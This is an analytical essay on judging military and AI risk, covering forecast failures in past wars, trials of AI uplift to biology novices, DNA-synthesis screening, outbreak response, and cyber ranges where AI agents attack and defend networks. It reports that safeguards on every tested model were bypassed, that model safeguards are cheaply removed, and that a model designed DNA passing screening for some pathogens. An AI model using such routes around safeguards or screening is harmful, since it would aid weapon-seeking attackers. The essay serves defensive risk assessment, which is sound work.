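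The main mistake was probably missing the asymmetries between the two sides. American tank crews could often see and hit Iraqi tanks from distances at which the Iraqis could not hit back. After more than five weeks of bombing, many Iraqi soldiers had deserted or were ready to surrender. A model that takes its loss rates from more even wars would miss both effects. The forecasts were public and numerical, so the size of the error is clear. But we cannot tell from a single war whether a model is wrong in general or only for very one-sided wars.

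Michael Desch, a political scientist at Notre Dame, suggests in *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014) that American performance in the 1991 Gulf War fits the optimists' view of the European balance better than Cohen's. The inference is shaky because the United States had months to assemble its forces and then attacked a weaker army in a desert, whereas NATO would have had to defend Europe against a stronger one, possibly at short notice.

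### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Western intelligence agencies correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine in February 2022, but they wrongly expected a quick Russian victory. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Angus King recalled officials saying that Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. Ukrainian forces made the Russians retreat from Kyiv after a few weeks, and later from much of the area around Kharkiv and the city of Kherson.

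Cohen and O'Brien (2024) examined faulty assessments of the Russian and Ukrainian armies in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study for CSIS. They collected 181 pieces of published analysis and commentary, and found that between 10 and 20 analysts dominated the discussion and largely agreed with one another.

Many assessments began with a static count of each side's forces. Russia had 900,000 active-duty troops to Ukraine's 209,000, a ratio of more than four to one, and 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160. But Strachan, who wrote the study's foreword, points out that Russia had only about 175,000 troops on the border at the end of 2021, fewer than Ukraine's active-duty total, although Ukraine could not put all of its troops at the front either. In one estimate that counted available units instead, Russia had more than 120 battalions to Ukraine's 50 or 60, a ratio of about two to one.

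Analysts also trusted methods that Russia had never tried against a comparable opponent. They praised its battalion tactical groups, small infantry units with their own tanks and artillery, which Russia abandoned after they did badly in Ukraine. They treated large exercises as proof of skill, although these were scripted to include few obstacles. They gave Russian pilots credit for bombing Syria, where they had gained little experience of flying through hostile air defenses, and the Russian air force then failed to suppress such defenses in Ukraine. Some analysts expected "shock and awe", an American idea from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so they were partly assuming that Russia would fight as the United States had.

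Analysts described Ukraine in much less detail than Russia. Cohen and O'Brien found fewer than five major think-tank reports that considered a possible war from Ukraine's side. By 2019 Ukraine had doubled its number of artillery battalions, and better use of combat control software had cut its artillery's deployment time by 80%. Analysts often discussed Ukrainian corruption as a military weakness but rarely discussed Russian corruption, and they mostly ignored Russian logistics. They also doubted that many Ukrainians would fight for their country.

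Some of the missing information was available. Britain, Canada and the United States had sent teams to train Ukrainian soldiers, and those teams knew how well the soldiers fought. According to Strachan, British officials filed the trainers' reports as routine defense cooperation and did not pass them to anyone making strategic assessments. The clearest failure was therefore in describing both sides in the same terms, and better secret intelligence on Russia would not have fixed it.

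The study is good evidence that experts were wrong and that they agreed with one another. It is weaker evidence about the causes, because it was done after the outcome was known and covers only unclassified work. Many of the statements it quotes are about what Russia "could" do, which is compatible with almost any result. Several retired officers who had helped train the Ukrainians were exceptions and were more optimistic, which gives the study's explanation some support.

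Specialists on Russia have replied to the criticism. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) warns against drawing sweeping conclusions about Russian military power from the failed invasion, and begins its explanation of the failure with Moscow's political misjudgments. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) argues that wars are inherently hard to predict. In the study's closing chapter, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), Cohen and O'Brien answer that anyone who believed wars were so hard to predict should have sounded less certain. They add that better political decisions would not have fixed Russia's supply system or protected its armored columns from ambush. Their point about certainty seems right only if it applies to everyone, including those who later became equally sure that Russia could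 not recover.

Kofman (2024), in *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023*, found that Russian forces had adapted and become more flexible and effective in defense that year, although they still took heavy losses in counterattacks. An analyst who treated Russia's performance in early 2022 as a fixed measure of its ability would have underestimated it, the opposite of the earlier mistake.

Cohen and O'Brien blame the overestimate of Russia's military on a small community whose members depended on one another for their careers, and on government-funded research in which people had reasons not to understate Russian strength. They found no dishonesty. The error made some governments hesitate to send Ukraine advanced weapons, because they expected it to lose before it could use them.

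### The Afghan army of 2021

In Afghanistan, similar counts made the defender look too strong. The Afghan security forces had about 300,000 members on paper, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. The United States had given them more than 600,000 weapons, 80,000 vehicles and 300 aircraft. Storch (2023), the Pentagon's inspector general, told Congress that the forces collapsed in August 2021 faster than US intelligence, the Afghan government or even the Taliban had expected.

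Many of the Afghan soldiers did not exist, and Task & Purpose reports estimates of the real number at the end of the war that range from 40,000 to 100,000. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), found that the military's measures of progress focused on inputs and outputs, which hid poor leadership and corruption. The Pentagon changed how it measured progress five times during the surge of US troops, so nobody could track long-term progress. The Afghans also depended on American air power, with 7,423 US airstrikes in 2019 alone, and on foreign contractors to maintain their aircraft. The soldiers lost much of their morale when that support ended.

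The evidence of these weaknesses is strong, though the Pentagon disputed some of the report's conclusions. It is less clear how predictable the collapse was. SIGAR's acting head told Defense One (2025) that its quarterly reports, which recorded a growing number of districts falling to the Taliban, had made the future predictable. But such a trend could show that the Taliban were gaining ground without showing how soon the government would fall. The congressionally created Afghanistan War Commission is still examining the intelligence assessments of what would follow a US withdrawal.

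### Secrecy and Marshall's record

Marshall's own record is much harder to judge. Desch wrote in December 2014 that Marshall's office had produced roughly 25 net assessments and that only one, a 1992 report on how new technology might transform war, had been declassified. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often the office was right. Supporters can point to successes, but some successes are likely by luck alone. If each of 25 assessments had an independent 10% chance of producing an impressive success by luck, the chance of at least one would be about 93%.

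The success Marshall's defenders cite most is his estimate of the Soviet defense burden, the share of its economy that the Soviet Union spent on its military. According to the Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Hand Behind American Foreign Policy*, the CIA thought the Soviet economy was 55% to 60% as large as the American one. Marshall paid for interviews with Soviet émigrés, which suggested it was only 25% to 30% as large. For a given level of military spending, halving the estimated size of the economy doubles the estimated burden. If Soviet military spending equaled 7% of American output, for example, the burden would be about 12% on the CIA's figures and about 25% on Marshall's. The heavier burden would make a long arms race much harder for the Soviet Union to sustain, so a prolonged competition would favor the United States.

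Desch is not convinced that the CIA was so wrong. He cites a declassified CIA study that found that by the mid-1970s the agency had dismissed fears of Soviet economic dominance. He also says Marshall wrongly believed that the Soviet Union used its strategic resources more efficiently than the United States did. Marshall could have been wrong about efficiency and still right about the Soviet military burden, since the two are different quantities. The Soviet collapse is consistent with a heavy burden, but it had other causes too, so it does not show how large the burden was.

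Some of Marshall's defenders object to scoring him as a forecaster. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Andy Marshall’s Century* explains that he distrusted predictions and wanted officials to consider a wider range of scenarios. That is a reasonable aim, but outsiders with access to the assessments could still check whether his office's scenarios included the events that mattered. They would also have to consider how many scenarios the office listed, since a long enough list would include almost any event.

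Influence is easier to study than accuracy, but it is a poor substitute because an assessment can be influential and wrong, as the forecasts about Ukraine were. Skypek (2007), in *The Office of Net Assessment and U.S. Defense Policy*, found that the office had the most influence under Defense Secretaries Harold Brown and Donald Rumsfeld and the least under Caspar Weinberger and William Cohen, though the Wall Street Journal says Marshall remained influential even under Weinberger.

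The office's financial ties make its secrecy more troubling. Desch reports that a think tank run by Marshall's former staff received almost $3 million a year from his office, about 40% of the think tank's budget. Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, both members of the think tank, wrote the admiring biography of Marshall that Desch was reviewing. These ties do not prove that anyone slanted an assessment, but outsiders had no way to find out.

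A forecast is easy to check if it gives a probability for a specific event by a specific date. One common measure is the Brier score. If *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score for one forecast is

$$(p-o)^2$$

A Brier score squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gave Kyiv a 95% chance of falling within two weeks would have scored 0.90, and someone who said 60% would have scored 0.36. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. A single war is not enough to rank forecasters, because someone who says 95% should still be wrong one time in twenty. But if an office recorded a few such forecasts in each of 25 assessments and released them after a delay, others could judge its record.

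### Mistakes that recur

Five kinds of mistake appear in these cases, and each has a counterpart in AI assessment:

- Analysts count assets that may never take part, as with Russia's 900,000 troops. An AI assessor would do the same by setting a model's benchmark scores against a list of the security products a company owns.
- They ignore organization and will, as with the Afghan army's leadership and morale. An AI assessor would do so by assuming that a bank's fraud team will work as well in the third week of an attack as on the first day.
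- They misjudge adaptation, as anyone did who expected Russia to keep fighting as it had in early 2022. An AI assessor would do so by assuming that criminals who use a new model clumsily in its first months will go on using it that way.
- They have incentives to inflate a threat, as researchers with defense funding did. In AI, security companies can sell more protection if a model looks dangerous, while a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to play the danger down.
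- They make forecasts nobody can check, because the work is secret or the wording is vague. A developer's warning that its model "could" enable serious attacks has the same defect unless it names an event, a date and a probability.

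## Biosecurity: what models add and what stands in the way

Most warnings that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon are based on how well it answers questions and writes instructions, which models already do very well. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would then face a society that can detect an outbreak, treat the sick and develop vaccines. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much a model's answers and instructions help someone working in a laboratory.

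### Writing a plan

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people with no scientific background wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

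Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the practical meaning of 4.7 depends on how often people succeed without a model:

| Success with the internet only | With a model, low end (2.8) | With a model, central estimate (4.7) | With a model, high end (7.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 20% | 29% |
| 20% | 41% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 74% | 82% | 89% |

Most people with a model still fail if only 5% succeed without one. If half succeed without one, they were already getting most of the help they needed from the internet.

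AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. It confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols could work. But the 4.7 figure covers only the writing of protocols, and instructions that work for a professional may be of little use to someone who has never handled the equipment.

Other tests on computers point the same way. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. That study had 57 participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials. The earlier trials it covers used older models and often had very few participants, and most found no significant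 effect.

### Working in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, and without being taught how, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used a model.

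That measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models making completion much less likely or about two and a half times as likely.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, far higher than the rates they saw. At the observed rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It was better able to detect a very large effect. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing the laboratory work by 4.7, as they did for writing protocols in AISI's study, about 19 of the 77 people with models should have finished, but only four did.

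The models did seem to help with parts of the work. People with a model grew cells successfully 69% of the time, compared with 55% for those without one, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all five tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the results, estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

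The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, could try again as often as they liked, and did not have to buy anything, hide what they were doing, or join the tasks into one continuous project. But the trial probably understated how much models could help an attacker today, because participants had only four hours of training in using them and the models tested are now more than a year old.

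The age of the models may matter a great deal here. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, worked with RAND to review the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as getting past a planning stage that needed only a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone on to use a workable plan, partly because the models had given bad advice. Twelve people eventually succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on stage was as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the earlier count.

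If all 60 people who reached the planning stage had received good advice and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Lack of manual skill was evidently not the only thing holding the novices back, though it is the problem newer models are least likely to solve.

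AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who consulted a model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link. Such a link would be hard to interpret, since persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

### Trials of 2026 models

Published trials of newer models have mostly tested planning. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 such mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. The best protocol in the trial had two such mistakes.

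The model alone averaged 4.0 critical mistakes across five runs, about the same as the biologists who used it. So the biologists apparently added little to its performance on this task, although the samples are small.

The chance of a protocol with no mistakes can rise quickly as the average falls from 4.3. If the 18 points were equally hard and independent, that chance would be about 0.03% at an average of 6.6 mistakes, 0.7% at 4.3, and 15% at 1.8, the level Anthropic treats as notable. Real mistakes probably cluster at a few hard points, which would change these figures, and even a perfect protocol would still have to work in practice.

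Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by having five three-person teams without the relevant expertise plan a catastrophic attack on paper. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in production and in acquiring materials. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

In a separate defensive exercise, six teams used the same model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. Anthropic suggests that the model canceled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but if all six teams were equally able, general biologists would take the top two places by luck one time in five. The teams' speed is more striking. They finished in 16 hours what graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

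The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another AI developer, Reflection, describes a small trial that compared novices using its Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, a competitor's model. The trial therefore tested only what Beam adds beyond Kimi K3. It involved no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection is at an early stage of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

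Developers have added safeguards without waiting for better trials. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic now treats several of its models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The remaining question for Anthropic is whether the models can replace the rare experts needed to make new ones. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's answer for Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably cannot, but objects that the judgment may depend on fewer than ten experts and that no outside group checked it.

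The trials by Hong and colleagues and by Anthropic used models without their usual safeguards, so an ordinary user would get less help than the participants did, though how much less depends on the model. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time experts needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes for one model to more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

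### Viruses designed by AI

Besides general chatbots, AI models trained on genetic sequences also matter in biology. King and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) used such models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs the team tested, 16 produced working viruses. Phages like these might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

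A success rate of about 5% is impressive for a whole genome, but the result depended heavily on the laboratory. At that rate, a group would have to build and test about 55 designs to have a 95% chance of getting one that works. King's team were specialists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research center in California. They started with a small, well-studied phage and knew how to test the results safely. Their models' training data excluded viruses that infect humans. The paper is good evidence that AI can design a simple virus with expert help, but it provides no evidence that a novice could use AI to do so.

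Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, reports that research using AI to design viruses is outpacing regulation, and Wong and Tee (2026) raise the same concern in *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. One reason is that many existing controls rely on lists of known organisms, and a designed sequence may not closely resemble anything listed.

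### Control of materials and DNA

The earliest defenses limit access to dangerous organisms and to the DNA that could be used to make them. The United States, for example, requires laboratories to register if they hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen orders by comparing each one with sequences from dangerous organisms and checking that the customer has a legitimate purpose.

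The usual measure of screening is coverage. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to screen and are commonly said to have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, though that estimate is old and rough. It leaves out suppliers that have not joined and laboratories that make DNA on their own machines.

Membership also does not guarantee that screening works. MIT researchers reported in 2024 that, in an FBI-approved exercise, 36 of 38 suppliers filled test orders they should have stopped. The pieces the researchers received were far from a working virus, but the result suggests that coverage figures greatly overstate the protection.

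Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a Microsoft-led team writing in *Science*, used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern and ran the resulting variants, more than 70,000 in all, through four screening programs. Their detection rates varied widely, and the weakest program flagged only about a quarter of the variants. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's developers on a fix. Afterward, the programs flagged 72% of the variants on average, and 97% of those that computer predictions rated most likely to keep working.

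The 97% figure is more relevant because a variant that doesn't function poses no threat. But it depends on those predictions, since the study did not make the proteins. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that would both function and pass screening. Mythos 5 succeeded for 2 of 10 pathogens with at least one screening method, though Anthropic doubts that small differences on the test carry over to the real world.

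Better screening software helps only at the suppliers that use it. If suppliers with 80% of capacity screen their orders and catch 97% of the dangerous ones, they would stop about 78% of dangerous orders placed at random across all suppliers. Raising detection to 99% would increase that to 79%, while extending screening to every supplier would increase it to 97%. Attackers do not choose suppliers at random, so the gap in coverage is worse than this calculation suggests.

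Closing the gap is mostly a legal matter, and the law is patchy:

- In the United States, rules issued in 2024 told institutions spending federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. They did not cover private buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2026, would make screening a duty for suppliers.
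- The European Commission proposed a binding duty in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and member governments.
- Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but following it is voluntary.

### Detecting an outbreak

If prevention fails, the damage depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the outbreak. When cases double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by five.

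Public health agencies increasingly measure their speed against the 7-1-7 target, which is to detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the authorities within one day, and complete the first response within another seven. Bochner and colleagues (2023), in *The Lancet Global Health*, applied it to 41 past outbreaks and similar events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials met the detection target in 54% of cases, the notification target in 71%, the response target in 49%, and all three in 27%.

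If the three steps were independent, you would expect only about 19% to meet every target. The actual figure is higher, which suggests that some places or kinds of outbreak do well at every step while others fail at several. A national average would hide the places where an outbreak could grow longest. The study covers only five countries and cannot include outbreaks that nobody recognized.

Wastewater testing can warn of an outbreak before people see a doctor. The US government's program has covered roughly 40% of the population. It misses homes with septic tanks and communities without a testing site. Its routine tests look for particular known pathogens, so a designed virus might go unnoticed until patients with unexplained symptoms reached a hospital. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal a new pathogen, but it costs more and can miss a virus that is still rare.

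### Vaccines and hospital care

For vaccines, the measure is the time from identifying a pathogen to having a product ready for use. Britain authorized the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments and the vaccine funder CEPI now aim for 100 days. Nobody has yet met that target in a real emergency with a new pathogen.

The 326 days were unusually short partly because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses. A less familiar pathogen could take much longer. The 326 days also cover only the time to authorization, before most people receive a dose. At the end of 2021, a year after vaccination began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Vaccine development capacity can also shrink. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500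 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type first authorized for COVID-19.

Stockpiles are faster but protect against fewer threats. The United States says it holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but that vaccine would not help against an unrelated virus. Masks and clean indoor air work against many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has identified, but people have to own the equipment and use it.

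Hospital capacity is usually measured in beds, especially intensive-care beds. Kadri and colleagues (2021), in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, studied what happens when those beds fill, using data on 144,116 COVID-19 patients at 558 US hospitals between March and August 2020. After allowing for differences between patients, they found that the odds of dying were twice as high in the most overloaded hospitals as in those under little strain. They estimated that overload might have caused almost a quarter of the deaths.

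That estimate may be too high if overloaded hospitals also received sicker patients than the records show. Even so, it is strong evidence that a hospital's quality of care in a normal month is a poor guide to its defensive capacity. A bed helps only if a trained nurse is available to care for the patient in it. The study also leaves out people who never reached a hospital and patients with other illnesses whose treatment was delayed.

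### The country that ranked first

The Global Health Security Index is meant to combine all these defenses into one score for each country. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first edition in October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The United States came first of 195 countries with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain came second. Within months, both were among the rich countries that COVID-19 hit hardest.

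In early studies, Abbey and colleagues (2020) concluded that the index did not predict how well wealthy countries responded, and Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores reported more cases and deaths.

Those comparisons had two serious problems. Countries that score well tend to count deaths more completely, and they tend to have older populations, for whom COVID-19 was far more dangerous. Suppose the virus kills 1% of infected old people and 0.01% of infected young people everywhere. If everyone is infected, a country where 20% of people are old loses 0.21% of its population, and one where 5% are old loses 0.06%. The first country appears to have done three and a half times worse, although both protected people equally well. If the second country records only a third of its deaths, the apparent difference grows to more than tenfold.

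Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, corrected for both problems. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which include those that nobody attributed to the virus. They then adjusted for each country's age structure. After these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower mortality on average.

This reply is convincing against the claim that preparedness made no difference or made things worse. Several of the researchers worked for the index's publisher, but the corrections are standard ones that a neutral analyst would also want. The result is less useful for judging whether a particular country is ready, because an index that is right on average can still be badly wrong about one country, even the one ranked highest. The association also does not show how much any single capability helped, because richer countries score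 higher and differ in many other ways that affect survival.

The index mostly recorded whether laws, plans and facilities existed, which made it close to a static count. It gave little indication of whether leaders would act on advice or whether the public would trust them. There was a warning sign in its detailed scores, where the United States ranked far lower for access to health care than it did overall.

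### What remains physical, and what remains untested

Models help least with the physical steps: getting materials, running equipment, producing something that works and noticing failures. The strength of this barrier is disputed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from long laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so society should not rely on attackers being inexperienced.

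The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports them. More than half of the novices without a model learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. But fewer than 7% completed all three core tasks, even in a laboratory that others had built and stocked. Most failed because they lacked experience, but a defense that stops 93% of those who try is weak if many try, and it does little against a trained biologist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may gain more from models than novices do, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Laboratory trials have concentrated on novices, so researchers know least about people with some training, who may be the most important group.

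Automation could weaken the physical barrier further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA. People still had to build it, prepare its chemicals and deal with some equipment failures, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells. Users of such a laboratory need less skill themselves, but they depend on the skilled people who build and maintain it. Whoever runs it could therefore check customers' requests, much as a DNA supplier can.

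COVID-19 tested vaccines and hospitals, and outbreaks regularly test detection. Researchers have tested screening, but there is no public record of how it performs against a determined attacker. No country has had to deal with several deliberate outbreaks at once, when laboratories, vaccine makers and hospitals would all be competing for the same staff and supplies, and neighboring countries might have none to lend.

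Exercises are a partial substitute. The report on Exercise Cygnus, a British simulation of severe influenza in 2016, concluded that the country's plans and capacity would not cope with a serious pandemic. Crimson Contagion, a US exercise in 2019, exposed confusion over who was in charge and shortages of medical supplies. Officials completed a draft report on it in October 2019, the month the index ranked the United States first.

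## Cyber security: attackers and defenders using the same models

Cyber security is the easiest field in which to test attack and defense together, because a security team can copy a company's network, attack the copy, restore it and attack it again the same week. A country cannot stage a real epidemic to test its hospitals. In cyber security, both sides act through software, so a model can play either one without physical work or a laboratory. The result is usually clear, because the attacker either controls a machine at the end or doesn't. A run costs tens or hundreds of dollars, while the best trial of novices in biology needed 153 people and eight weeks.

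In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which programs looked for flaws, patched their own software and attacked their rivals' software without human intervention. Most evaluations of AI models since then have tested only attack.

### The same network, with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on the same networks with and without an AI agent defending them. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a small model that an organization can run on its own computers. Defenders read the logs and could add firewall rules, change passwords, stop programs or disconnect a machine.

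The first tests used two simulated company networks, with an hour for each session. The attacker had to capture flags placed on the machines. The researchers tried three ways of placing defenders: one agent on a single machine at a chokepoint, a separate agent on every machine, and one central agent with administrator access to the whole network. These are the results with Opus 4.6 defending:

| Defense | Flags lost, 6-machine network | Flags lost, 30-machine network | Computing cost of the defense |
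|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | none |
| One agent at a chokepoint | 4 of 6 | 18, 20 or 21 of 30, depending on the machine | about $10 and $2 |
| One agent per machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $11 and $63 |
| One central agent | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $2.81 and $1.31 |

Alias2-mini did almost exactly as well. Guarding a chokepoint barely helped on the larger network because ten web servers had the same weakness, and protecting one left the other nine exposed.

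The zeros for the larger network overstate the defenders' success, because the defenders blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach any of the servers. A retailer that did this would also lock out its customers. The score counted only flags, so the outage did not count against the defenders.

The researchers then used two more realistic exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that trains military and government teams. The defender received a map of the network, the administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. On a corporate network without a defender, the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines it found in 4 hours 11 minutes. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took over only six machines in 12 hours 9 minutes, but it still gained control of the system that manages every user account. The defender had changed the users' passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring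 system, whose logs contained the users' new passwords.

Alias2-mini failed to defend this network. It detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, and removed old malware that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it never changed the passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out. The attacker again took over 11 machines.

The other exercise simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency, and the attacker took no machines from either defender. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker in 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. Alias2-mini never detected the attacker and put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. Strong passwords and other protections already in place stopped the attack.

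Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarize these results by saying that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55% of its undefended level. The 55% comes from the corporate network, where the attacker took six machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 11 when there was no defender. The range omits the defenses that did little or nothing. Chokepoint defenders on the 30-machine network left the attacker with 90% to 105% of its undefended success, and alias2-mini left it with 100% on the corporate network.

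The researchers appear to have run each defended setup only once. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Their undefended runs also varied a lot. In an earlier session on the corporate network with no defender, the attacker took six machines, partly because some workstations crashed. It took the same number against Opus 4.6. In the healthcare and government exercise, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take everything, and it took three machines in a session of about four hours. The defended runs lasted between four and a half and seven hours, so the four-hour session is the fairer comparison, and by that measure the defenders reduced the losses from about three machines to none.

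The attacker was also easy to detect. Although told to be stealthy, it scanned the network and guessed passwords so noisily that the researchers think their results probably overstate how well the defenders detect intruders. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and the other commercial researchers work for CYBER RANGES. Both companies benefit if AI defenders look promising, but the researchers describe the failures in detail, including those of alias2-mini.

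They also argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain difficult as models improve, because both sides draw on the same progress, but they did not test this. In the example of a program with ten unknown flaws, equal progress helped the attacker before it helped the defender. Researchers could test their argument fairly simply by running one exercise many times with an old model on both sides, and then again with a new model on both sides.

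### Other tests that include a defense

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone et al., 2025) did penalize outages. It tested AI agents in 23 contests in which each side attacked the other's machine and protected its own. Defense appeared to have a clear advantage when it only required patching a flaw, which agents did in 54.3% of cases, while they broke into the other machine in 28.3%. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep the service running, and to 15.2% when they had to keep every intruder out as well. Neither of these lower rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but with so few contests, a real gap of ten points could easily have gone undetected. Balassone also worked on *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

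*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger public test built from 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some networks contain decoys, protective software or an operator who reacts to suspicious activity. The best of six AI systems, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside company networks. The systems set off decoys and left warning signs, although they sometimes altered their attacks to get past protective software. The overall scores combine results from networks with and without such defenses, so they don't measure how much the defenses helped.

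The effect of hints is more informative for a defender. Given more specific information about the location and type of the weaknesses, GPT-5.5 solved 33.0% of the web tasks and 46.3% of the others. An organization should know these things about its own systems before any attacker does, which would give its model an initial advantage. Many organizations lose this advantage because they have no complete list of what they have connected to the internet.

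AISI has not published a test on a range that a team was actively defending, but the Zero Energy range had some automatic defenses. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that Zero Energy ran endpoint protection, software on each computer that blocks suspicious activity. AISI had to switch off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. On the other hand, the network had none of the forgotten old systems that make most real companies easier to attack.

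GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A model with a 74% success rate would do that less than 3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

In another experiment, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, which had the same detection and defenses as the live version. Every model found something worth fixing. This is good evidence that recent models, even those that aren't the latest, are useful to defenders for checking their own systems.

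### How long the attacker has

A defender who watches the network has to notice the attack before it succeeds. Suppose defenders detect intruders at a constant rate, so that they find half of them within *m* hours. The chance that an attack lasting *T* hours finishes before anyone notices is then

$$2^{-T/m}$$

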